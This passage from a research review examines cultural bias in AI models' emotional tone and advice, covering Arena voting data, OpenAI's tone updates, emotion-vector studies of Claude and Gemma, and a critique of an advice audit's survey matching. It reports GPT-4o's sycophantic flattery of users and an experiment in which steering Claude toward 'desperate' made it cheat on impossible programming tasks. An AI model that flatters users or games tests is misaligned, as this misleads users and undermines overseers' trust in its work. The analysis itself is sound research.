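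The warm American persona is fairly stable, since it appeared in both formats in five of the six models, but the models' answers about whether Latin Americans or Americans are more expressive are not stable at all.

### Why a user's language is a poor signal

Several studies have tested whether models adjust how they treat emotion when people write to them in their own language. One of the earliest, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), examined an older type of model that represents words as points in space. It found that training on many languages together made Spanish, Chinese and Japanese emotion words more similar to their English counterparts. It also tested whether GPT-3 was more likely to complete a sentence with pride in English and with shame in Japanese, as research on people would predict, and found no consistent difference.

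Their most practical test used 19 questions, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. They asked GPT-4 these questions either in English, telling it that it lived in a particular country, or in that country's language, without naming the country. Volunteers rated how well the answers fitted the culture. For China and Japan, the answers fitted less well when the questions were in the local language.

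In one example, GPT-4 replied in English that a person living in Japan would feel nervous about confronting a friend at the friend's home. In Japanese, it said the experience would be fun and exciting. The Japanese question used a word that can also mean a contest, so GPT-4 may have been describing a game rather than reflecting an American ideal of excitement. The study had only two volunteers per language, so its results are preliminary.

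In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions about everyday situations and collected answers from people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Emirates. The options were joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion. Agreement between countries was low. The most common answers in Germany and India matched on only 29% of the questions.

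GPT-4 often missed such differences even when the prompt named the country. For all six countries, it predicted that people would feel guilty about not tipping a waiter, but most people in Germany and the Emirates would feel nothing in particular. It also predicted anger about an arranged marriage in every country, though this was the usual answer only in the United States and the Emirates. Both predictions matched the American answer, but not all of its predictions did. It predicted no emotion about a guest who wears black to a wedding, while Americans tended to say sadness.

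When Belay and colleagues named Ethiopia in the question, GPT-4 chose the correct emotion 54% of the time in English but only 29% of the time in Amharic. For Mexico, its accuracy was about the same in English (64%) and Spanish (65%). When the question was in Hindi, adding that the person lived in India improved GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points. The results can't be used to test for differences in arousal, since joy was the only pleasant emotion among the options.

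The newer studies also suggest that writing in a culture's language isn't enough to make a model use what it knows about that culture. Bhattacharyya and colleagues matched the Mexican and Chilean data better when they asked in English than in Spanish, even though Spanish is widely used. For Gemini, the number of human trends reproduced minus the number reversed was 2 in Spanish and 6 in English. On CEDAR's Japanese items with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 was right 30% of the time with Japanese instructions and 44% with English ones.

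### Where the tests agree

The studies' methods differ too much to combine their numbers, but some of their results agree. Hu and colleagues found that the developer's country poorly predicted a model's answers, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found no meaningful difference between American, European and Chinese models. Haslett and colleagues had found the same for moral values.

The tests also suggest that models' lean toward high-arousal feelings depends on the task. It appeared when systems drew a person who had succeeded and when they guessed what someone would feel, but not when GPT-4o and ERNIE rated or described their own ideal state, where calm came first. This last result is the most direct evidence so far on models' ideal feelings, and it goes against the claim that they treat excitement as the best way to feel. However, it comes from two models that are now old, and each question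 was worded only one way.

Models may be better at predicting what Americans feel than how they express it. In CEDAR, models predicted English speakers' feelings better than most other groups', but in other tests they did poorly on how Americans express feelings. One possible explanation is that models learn from English text what Americans usually feel about a late guest or a lost job, but their habits as friendly assistants distort their estimates of how much pride or anger Americans would show.

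None of these studies compared a model's preference for calm over excitement with that of people from several cultures, using the same questions and the same correction for how each uses the scale. Tsai and colleagues have already pooled 31,034 sets of human answers for such a comparison. Researchers would still need to give current models the same questionnaire, including the items on unpleasant feelings, in several wordings and languages.

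## How training makes an assistant more or less enthusiastic

The effect of preference training is easier to see in the tone of a model's replies than in how it rates feelings, partly because developers have had to explain publicly why the tone changed.

### How a preference becomes a habit

Preference training usually works in three steps:

1. People, or another model acting as a judge, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
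2. A reward model learns to score answers, so that the ones the judges picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The second step commonly relies on a logistic formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

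If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The formula also works backwards, from a win rate to a score difference:

score difference = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Suppose judges prefer cheerful answers to neutral ones 64% of the time. The score difference is then ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58. This number doesn't show why the judges preferred the cheerful answers. If those answers were also more complete, some of the preference for completeness could be wrongly attributed to cheerfulness.

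The third step can turn a mild preference into a very strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score difference / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If a model starts out equally likely to answer cheerfully or neutrally, a β of 1 makes it cheerful 64% of the time, which matches the judges' choices. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 315 to 1 and the model is cheerful 99.7% of the time, even though the judges preferred the neutral answer in more than a third of comparisons.

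That calculation is idealised, because real answers differ in much more than tone and real training stops short of the optimum. Developers also reward several things at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among these, and explains that the weight given to each shapes how the model behaves. A preference for cheerful answers therefore has more effect when the developer gives more weight to what users like.

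### What Arena's voters reward

The 64% in the example is a real figure from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Arena published an analysis of how tone affects those votes. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the assistant's tone in each conversation into one of five categories. It then fitted a logistic regression with terms for tone, emojis, length and formatting to estimate how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style.

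Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Once Arena controlled for style and tone, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A developer that wanted to rank high on the uncorrected leaderboard therefore had a reason to make its model more cheerful.

Arena acknowledges that this evidence is observational, so the more cheerful answers may simply have been better. It also reports that positive tone still had a strong effect when the regression left out formatting. But that check doesn't help much, because a regression without formatting can attribute any effect of formatting to tone.

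A bigger problem for the question of excitement and calm is how Arena described the categories to Gemini:

| Category | Part of the description |
|---|---|
| Very positive | enthusiastic, excited, very cheerful |
| Positive | friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful |
| Neutral | calm, factual, minimal emotion |
| Negative | mildly critical, frustrated |
| Very negative | angry, sarcastic |

The "neutral" category includes both "calm" and "minimal emotion". A gentle reply to someone whose father has died and a list of tax rates could both count as neutral, though Gemini might have labeled the gentle reply "positive" because it is supportive. When neutral answers lose, we can't tell from the votes whether people dislike calm replies or unemotional ones.

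The categories also mix valence with arousal, since both ends of the scale are energetic and the middle is calm. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's explanation is that some people ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does. This is simpler than another possible explanation, that voters like energy of any kind. A better test would score pleasantness and energy separately, as Cho and colleagues did for social media posts, and compare warm, calm answers with warm, excited ones that give the same information.

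Arena doesn't break the votes down by country, so we can't tell from its results whether the preference for cheerful answers is Western. Durmus and colleagues wrote that the feedback used to train Anthropic's 2023 model came mainly from North Americans, so a regional influence on that model is plausible. To show a Western bias in the judging itself, researchers would need to find, for example, that Japanese voters reward enthusiasm less than American voters do.

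### ChatGPT's changing tone

The best-documented case of user feedback changing an assistant's tone is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes this to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's longer follow-up account, the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

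The update combined several changes, including some to memory, so it can't show the effect of any one of them. Sycophancy is also different from enthusiasm. An assistant can be sycophantic without being cheerful, for example by telling a furious user he is right to be furious. Besides flattery, OpenAI's list of problems includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

A few months later OpenAI had the opposite problem. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and users complained that it was less friendly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company responded by adding small touches such as "Good question" and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. OpenAI announced the next version that November in *GPT‑5.1*, describing it as warmer again and offering a choice of preset personalities.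 Simo, an OpenAI executive, conceded in a newsletter post about the release, *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, that one default could not meet everyone's needs.

On 19 December 2025, OpenAI began letting users turn ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and emojis up or down separately. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links these settings to the complaints about GPT-5. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines more warmth as sounding kinder and more sincere, and less enthusiasm as sounding calmer and more objective. In principle, a user can therefore ask for an assistant that is both warm and calm, a combination that Arena's categories could not identify.

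One example on the same help page, however, suggests that turning down enthusiasm can also remove friendliness. The less enthusiastic answer to someone preparing for a job interview begins, "Interview preparation is generally improved by researching the company", which sounds no warmer than the example with less warmth. OpenAI gives no example with the two settings combined.

OpenAI kept adjusting the default in 2026:

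- In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February "more measured and grounded in tone", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which cut down on phrases such as "take a breath". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) reports that some users had felt infantilized by them.
- In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised fewer gratuitous emojis while keeping the model's warmth.
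- In June it made the same model "more fun to talk to", as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.
- In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more direct answers, and corrections where simply agreeing with the user would not help.

A calmer assistant may not suit everyone, because pushing calm on users can annoy them as much as pushing excitement. In the March complaints, people who only wanted information objected to an assistant that assumed they were panicking and told them to settle down.

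These are OpenAI's descriptions of the changes it intended, not measurements of how energetic the replies were. They do show how often the company revised the default, and in how many directions.

GPT-6.2, which paid ChatGPT subscribers began to receive on 23 November 2026, follows complex instructions better than the previous version but also sticks more closely to its default behaviour. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that its success rate fell from 60.6% to 48.6% on tests where a user has a legitimate reason to want something other than the default. The article's example is arguing one side of a controversial topic, so the drop may not apply to tone. If it does, the default tone matters more than it did before, because users are less able to change it.

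### How training changed Claude

The strongest evidence against the idea that training always makes an assistant more excited comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to particular emotions. They found them as follows:

1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
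2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
3. The researchers fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged it for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, and also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

This produced one "emotion vector" per word. The researchers could then measure how closely the model's activity at any moment matched, say, the vector for "enthusiastic". These measurements show which emotion concepts are active in the model, but Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that the model feels anything.

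The vectors roughly reproduced Russell's two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, though they captured pleasantness somewhat better. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, the main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at .81, and the next axis with ratings of arousal at .66.

The researchers compared the base model, which had only been pretrained, with the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave both models neutral and emotionally challenging questions, and took readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Overall, post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) moved the model towards lower arousal and lower valence. Readings rose for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and fell for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts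 and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, also lists "exasperated" among the emotions whose readings fell.

In one prompt, the user called the model the wisest AI they had ever met. The base model replied that it was flattered but not perfect. The finished model called the praise inaccurate and a bit uncomfortable to receive.

Post-training changed the emotion readings in much the same way on neutral and challenging prompts. For each emotion, the researchers calculated how far the reading moved between the base model and the finished one on each kind of prompt, and the two sets of changes correlated at .90 across emotions. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the assistant's general manner, not just its response to difficult conversations.

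The .90 describes how consistent the change was, not how large. In a separate comparison, the finished model's readings still correlated with the base model's at .83 on neutral prompts and .67 on challenging ones, which gives some idea of the size. Post-training adjusted the emotional profile the model had learned from human writing but didn't replace it.

### What the Claude result leaves open

The readings come from a single point in the conversation. To check whether they predict the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues compared them with readings from the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answers to eight prompts. The correlation was .87. But both sets of readings come from the emotion vectors, so the correlation doesn't establish that a person would find the replies more subdued. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector while the model worked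 on impossible programming tasks. The model cheated more, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation.

The researchers also used the same vectors for both models, assuming that a pattern meaning "enthusiastic" in the finished model meant the same in the base model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. It compared how well the main axes of emotion in base and tuned models matched human ratings, at three model sizes. On average, tuning raised the correlation for valence (pleasantness) by .056 and lowered the correlation for arousal by .083. Both changes were well below the threshold of .15 set in advance. However, the arousal correlation fell at every size, so readings of arousal may carry over between models less reliably than readings of valence.

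Post-training includes many steps, and we can't tell from the comparison which of them made Claude gloomier. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the model away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That fits the words on the list, but it is an interpretation. The result also covers only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

This finding contradicts the claim that post-training must make a model more excited, but it doesn't show a shift from an American ideal to an East Asian one. Gloom and sadness are unpleasant, unlike calm and contentment, and people in Tsai and colleagues' studies didn't want to feel gloomy in either region.

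A less energetic model isn't necessarily colder. In the eight test conversations, the "loving" vector became more active just before every reply, whether the user was frightened, bored or rude. Users also can't rely on a calmer assistant to be honest rather than flattering. When the researchers artificially strengthened any of the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm", the model became more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher.

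### Similar models, different temperaments

One model from one company could be an exception. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine models from six developers, although they studied distress instead of enthusiasm. They gave each model a task, repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong, and had another model score the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher. For every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of conversations did.

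To find out where the difference came from, the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Base models are not trained to chat, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a reply and scored the continuation. The three base models were broadly similar, but post-training increased expressions of frustration in Gemma and reduced them in the other two. When the opening was neutral, the post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

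The openings came from Gemma's replies, which could have favoured Gemma's style, although the researchers had another model paraphrase them to reduce that risk. The absolute difference from a neutral start is also small. Still, the study is good evidence that developers can start with similar models and end up with different emotional styles.

The researchers made Gemma calmer with only 280 pairs of answers, each containing a frustrated answer and a calm one to the same kind of puzzle. They trained it to prefer the calm answers using direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Across their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss in mathematics or reasoning. Telling the model to stay calm had worked less well. In three-round conversations, 10.5% of its replies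 still scored 5 or higher for frustration.

"Calm" here means free of frustration, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a developer could replace excitement with contentment. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, comes closer to testing this by treating the desired tone, such as "mildly downcast but calm", as a point on Russell's two dimensions, valence (pleasantness) and arousal (energy). Kim uses an automated scorer to estimate both for each sample answer, then measures the answer's straight-line distance from the target, as Tao and colleagues did on the cultural map. Kim then pairs answers so that one is clearly closer to the target, and trains the model to prefer it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average distance by 33% compared with describing the tone in an instruction. The correlation between target and result was .93 for valence and .75 for arousal, so arousal was harder to control.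 The model's score on a broad test of knowledge didn't change.

The same training procedure can therefore make a model cheerful or subdued, depending on which tone the judges reward or the training pairs mark as preferred.

### The "American smile"

A model might also pick up an upbeat style from its training data, without any judges, and images gave an early hint of this. In 2023 the writer Jenka Gurfinkel observed that AI-generated selfies gave people from very different periods and cultures the same kind of smile, which she attributed to American-influenced pictures dominating the data. In *AI and the American Smile*, Downes objects that the prompt asked for everyone to smile at the camera. He also points out that the stern photographs used for comparison reflect an outsider's view of their subjects, and that nobody knows how an Aztec warrior would have posed for a selfie.

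The objection about the prompt is strong because it explains why everybody smiled, but it doesn't explain why the smiles looked alike. Downes and Gurfinkel largely agree about what caused the similarity, but disagree about whether it is a fault. Downes says that most selfies show broad American smiles, so the generator was unlikely to produce anything else.

Hu and colleagues ran a fairer test by asking for pictures of personal success without mentioning smiling, and the American generator still drew almost nothing but excitement. This is better evidence than the selfies, but both results come from image generators, which can behave quite differently from the models that write text.

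### A property of models or a product choice

The evidence suggests that an assistant's enthusiasm is a product choice rather than a general result of training. Post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less exuberant, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT in several directions within a year. There still seems to be a general pressure towards cheerfulness, because people who vote on model responses reward it and companies compete for users. How much this pressure affects a model depends on what else its developer rewards.

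GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's gloominess were choices in the sense that they were side effects of decisions about what to reward, and the companies could change those decisions once they noticed the effects. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o flatter users, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted Claude to be gloomy.

It is harder to say whether the choice is a Western one, because neither Arena's analysis nor OpenAI's accounts of its updates separate users by country. OpenAI has admitted that a single default can't suit people in every culture, but its changes mostly followed complaints, and the complaints that made the news were in English on sites such as Reddit. Someone in Osaka who finds ChatGPT too excitable but doesn't complain probably has less influence on the default than an American who posts about it.

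## Advice on personal dilemmas and predictions of life satisfaction

An assistant can give advice that doesn't suit the person who asked, whatever its tone. Jeripity Venkata's audit is the most direct test of this across countries, but it matched most of its dilemmas to the wrong survey questions. This greatly weakens its main result, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers.

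### How the audit works

The audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. In most of them, what a person wants conflicts with what family, community or an authority expects. For example, a student wants to leave a degree that their parents took out loans to pay for, and an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. The models gave 90 answers for each of nine countries and 30 for the United States, 840 in total.

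The two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata also converted each country's average answer to a World Values Survey question into a score from 1 to 5, and compared the two:

gap = advice score − country's survey score

In one dilemma, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career after marriage. For India, the advice scored 3.9 on individualism, while the survey score was 2.08. On this measure, the advice was far more individualist than Indians are.

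The audit reports average gaps of +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and +0.68 for Germany. Its appendix has enough data to calculate the gap for all ten countries:

| Country | Advice score | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
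| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

These figures reproduce the audit's overall gap. They also show larger gaps for Russia and China than for India, although the audit reports that Nigeria and India had the largest gaps.

The gap is almost the same for Americans as for Germans. If the scores are right, the advice was too individualist for Americans as well, and the models exaggerated a Western value rather than reproducing Westerners' views.

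### The wrong survey questions

The scores are probably not right. The question list of the World Values Survey (2023) shows that four of the five questions the audit relied on are about something else:

| Question | What the audit used it for | What the survey asked about | Dilemmas affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
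| Q75 | Women's careers | Confidence in universities | Career after marriage |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event |

Only the last row is labelled correctly, so the error affects eight of the ten dilemmas.

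The audit's scores fit the wrong questions, so the error is not limited to the question numbers. In Japan, 80.6% of people told the World Values Survey that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, and the audit gives Japan the maximum "divorce" score of 5.00. In the United States, 55.4% said it would be a good thing (World Values Survey, 2024), and the American score is 2.10.

India and Germany have almost identical "divorce" scores (2.39 and 2.35). Yet Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that 65% of Indians and 5% of Germans consider divorce morally unacceptable.

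For the dilemma in the Indian example, the appendix gives India a survey score of 1.00 instead of 2.08, and only 1.00 reproduces the published average for India. With that score, the gap would be +2.90. But a score of 1.00 means that Indians have a lot of confidence in their universities, which has little bearing on whether a wife should keep her job.

Jeripity Venkata checked the matching by having GPT-4o choose a survey question for each dilemma. GPT-4o's choices agreed fairly well with the original ones (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but the check evidently didn't reveal the wrong labels.

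### The unhappy marriage and the Japanese exception

The dilemma most relevant to happiness is about a couple with young children and "no warmth left" between them. One spouse wants to stay together for the children even without happiness, and both families call divorce wrong. The audit reports a gap of +1.44 for this dilemma, almost twice the overall average.

The advice itself wasn't unusual, though. Adding the gap back to the survey scores gives an average advice score of about 3.9, compared with 3.8 across all ten dilemmas. The gap is large because the survey score, which measures how people feel about respect for authority, is low.

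There is a similar weakness in Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that the models treated Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of a group-oriented Japan. The advice for Japan scored about the same as the advice for Mexico and China. Japan stands out because its survey score is the highest of the ten, helped by four scores of 5.00, two for rejecting authority and two for considering religion unimportant.

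When Jeripity Venkata left out the dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, the gap for Japan was still −0.48, so the question about authority can't be the only cause. However, five of the seven remaining dilemmas rely on trust in government or attitudes to female executives. The models may well stereotype Japan, but this comparison is poor evidence that they do.

### Whether better questions would change the result

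The survey has closer matches for several dilemmas, with questions on whether divorce is justifiable, whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, and whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life.

Rojas López (2026), in *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo*, used the real divorce question, which runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always). The average was 3.8 in Africa, 3.9 in Asia, 5.2 in Latin America and 6.5 in Europe and North America. Rescaled to five points, these averages are about 2.2, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.4. Advice that scores 3.9 on the five-point scale would still be above all four, and furthest above Africa and Asia. The general direction of the audit's finding could therefore still hold after a correction, at least for marriage.

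The size of the gap would still mean little, because the two scores are on different scales. For the judges, 3 means balanced advice. The survey scores seem to come from stretching the countries' averages so that the lowest becomes 1 and the highest 5. In the World Values Survey, 88% of people in Germany disagreed that men make better executives, and the average answer was about 3.4 out of 4. Converting that directly to the 1-to-5 scale gives 4.2, but the audit gives Germany 5.00.

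A national average is also an odd standard for advice to one person. Somebody who disapproves of divorce in general may still tell a miserable sister to leave. The audit didn't survey people in the ten countries on what they would advise, and by its own account it doesn't measure what users there want. The dilemmas also tend to favour the individual. The student feels "suffocated every day", and the wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, so a considerate relative in any country might take their side.

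### What the advice scores show on their own

The labelling error doesn't affect the advice scores, because they don't depend on the survey. The scores averaged about 3.8, on the individualist side of balanced. India was the exception at 3.04, which is roughly balanced. The models therefore treated countries differently, but this doesn't establish that their advice was more suitable.

The strongest result was for personal autonomy, where the answers averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and scored high for every dilemma. This figure comes from DeepSeek-V3 alone, because Llama put nearly every score except the main one close to the middle of the scale.

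Even the main scores should be read with some caution. No human scored any of the answers, and the two judges agreed only moderately about which were more individualist. Averaging hundreds of answers would largely cancel out random disagreement, but not a bias that both judges shared. The instructions also told the judges which country the user came from, so they could have scored identical advice differently for a German and an Indian.

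All three assistants were also American. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favoured harmony. Haslett and colleagues found no such split in moral judgements, so it is unclear whether a Chinese assistant would advise the unhappy couple differently.

### Compared with Reddit, models are cautious

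The models look much less likely to free people from their obligations when their advice is compared with that of people on Reddit's relationship advice forum. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested four models, all smaller and cheaper than those in the audit except DeepSeek v3.2. Each model answered 11,565 posts, and van Nuenen used lists of words and phrases to compare the style of its advice with that of the highest-voted substantial comment on each post.

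One man had saved for eight years and resented that his girlfriend, who earned less, couldn't share the cost of a house. The top comment told him to break up with her because she deserved someone better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings and suggested reflection and open communication.

That difference was typical. In the human comments, language encouraging or permitting action was about five times as common as language validating feelings. In the models' answers, validating language was the more common by about four to one.

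The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so uncertainty about the situation doesn't fully explain their advice. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, the models recommended leaving only about half as often as people did. Many of these posts were about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety.

Van Nuenen points out that Reddit is an extreme standard because voters reward blunt advice. Commenters also assume that a person has the money and somewhere to go. The models' caution could be wise in an ordinary quarrel but dangerous in an abusive relationship.

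A high autonomy score might reflect statements such as "Only you can decide," which treat the decision as the individual's own without recommending either choice. An assistant could say this to everyone and score as strongly individualist while rarely telling anybody to leave.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

Advice depends partly on what the adviser thinks makes people's lives go well. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this by having four language models predict the life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B a description of each person, including country, age, income, health and religion.

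On average, GPT and Llama were wrong by 1.57 points and Gemma by 1.80, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey data and tested it on the rest, while the language models had no such training. But governments are most likely to want such predictions where they lack survey data, and the regression would lose its advantage there.

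The models underestimated the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within 0.5 points of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2, even though the descriptions named the country.

The models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and underestimated it in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access. The researchers think this is because the models learned from text that mostly comes from richer places.

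Gemma fits that explanation less well. It was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate in Mexico. Its predictions averaged 6.0, while the true average was 7.0, so it may have done well in Iraq only because it predicted low values everywhere.

### What the models think matters

To see which circumstances the models considered important, the researchers ran the same regression on the real answers and on each model's predictions. The models made four factors matter too much:

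- education (except in Claude's predictions)
- the importance a person attaches to democracy
- unemployment
- poor health

People who are unemployed or in poor health are much less satisfied with their lives, but the models overestimated the difference. They gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom and control people feel they have over their lives.

Satisfaction also rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, where extra money may pay for food or medicine. All four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, which was too shallow for less developed countries and too steep for more developed ones.

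This error could affect the advice models give. If someone in Nairobi were choosing between a better-paid job and another degree, a model with these assumptions might overrate the degree. This is a guess, because the researchers tested predictions, not recommendations.

### Unicorns, dinosaurs and similar wording

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models rely on how similar things sound. Success and education often appear together in writing, for example, so a model might assume that education brings satisfaction. They tested this with invented facts:

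1. They gave the models fake research papers showing that one strange habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction, while another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it.
2. They wrote five further habits whose wording fell between the two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping a dragon as a pet.
3. They added one habit at a time to descriptions of people and asked for new predictions.

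The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually across the range of habits, although no paper had mentioned the habits in between. When the fake papers swapped the two effects, the pattern reversed. Papers on unrelated subjects did not produce this pattern. Claude's predictions leaned the same way as the other models', but too slightly to be a clear result.

The researchers interpret this as reliance on wording instead of understanding. But it isn't obviously a mistake, since a person who believed that unicorn voices make people happy might reasonably expect the same of other mythical beings. The experiment shows that three of the models generalize from text they are given to similar-sounding cases, but not that this tendency caused their errors about education or income.

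### One sentence about Africa

The researchers also tried to correct Claude's errors for African countries by telling it that people in sub-Saharan countries tend to report lower satisfaction than people in many other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya then fell below the American level, as they should, and its errors there shrank considerably, though the predictions were still too high.

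The sentence also changed predictions for countries it didn't mention, including some in Latin America, and it gave Claude part of the answer. The information that Kenyans are less satisfied on average doesn't help a model identify what would make a particular Kenyan more satisfied.

The journal version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that models are "not valid or ethical substitutes for direct human self-reports".

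### Recommending autonomy without expecting it to satisfy

All four models underestimated how closely feeling free is related to life satisfaction, which would be surprising if they recommended autonomy because they associated it with happiness. Their emphasis on autonomy in the audit might instead come from a convention that advisers should respect the other person's choice.

This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models, and being satisfied may itself make people feel freer. Still, it is a reason not to treat individualist advice as proof that a model has an individualist idea of happiness.

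The prediction study is the stronger evidence that models apply one pattern too widely, because it compares their predictions with what people said about their own lives. However, it covers how satisfied people are, not how satisfied they would ideally be.

Neither study measured arousal. After leaving an unhappy marriage, a person might travel and meet new people, or enjoy a quiet life alone. The audit's judges could give advice to do either the same score for individualism, and both lives could have a predicted satisfaction of 7.

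## Whether models change how people feel and express themselves

For a model's emotional habits to become a user's own, several things would have to happen:

1. The person often reads what the model writes.
2. The person copies its wording or follows its advice.
3. The effect lasts or builds up, so that it is still there when the person isn't using the model.
4. People around the user get used to the new style and start to expect it.

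Surveys support the first step and randomized experiments support the second. There is much less evidence for the third, and the fourth is mostly conjecture. Even if all four happened, people might express more excitement without wanting to feel it.

Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. That is a lot of exposure, but an American style of emotional expression would change people least in the United States.

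### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

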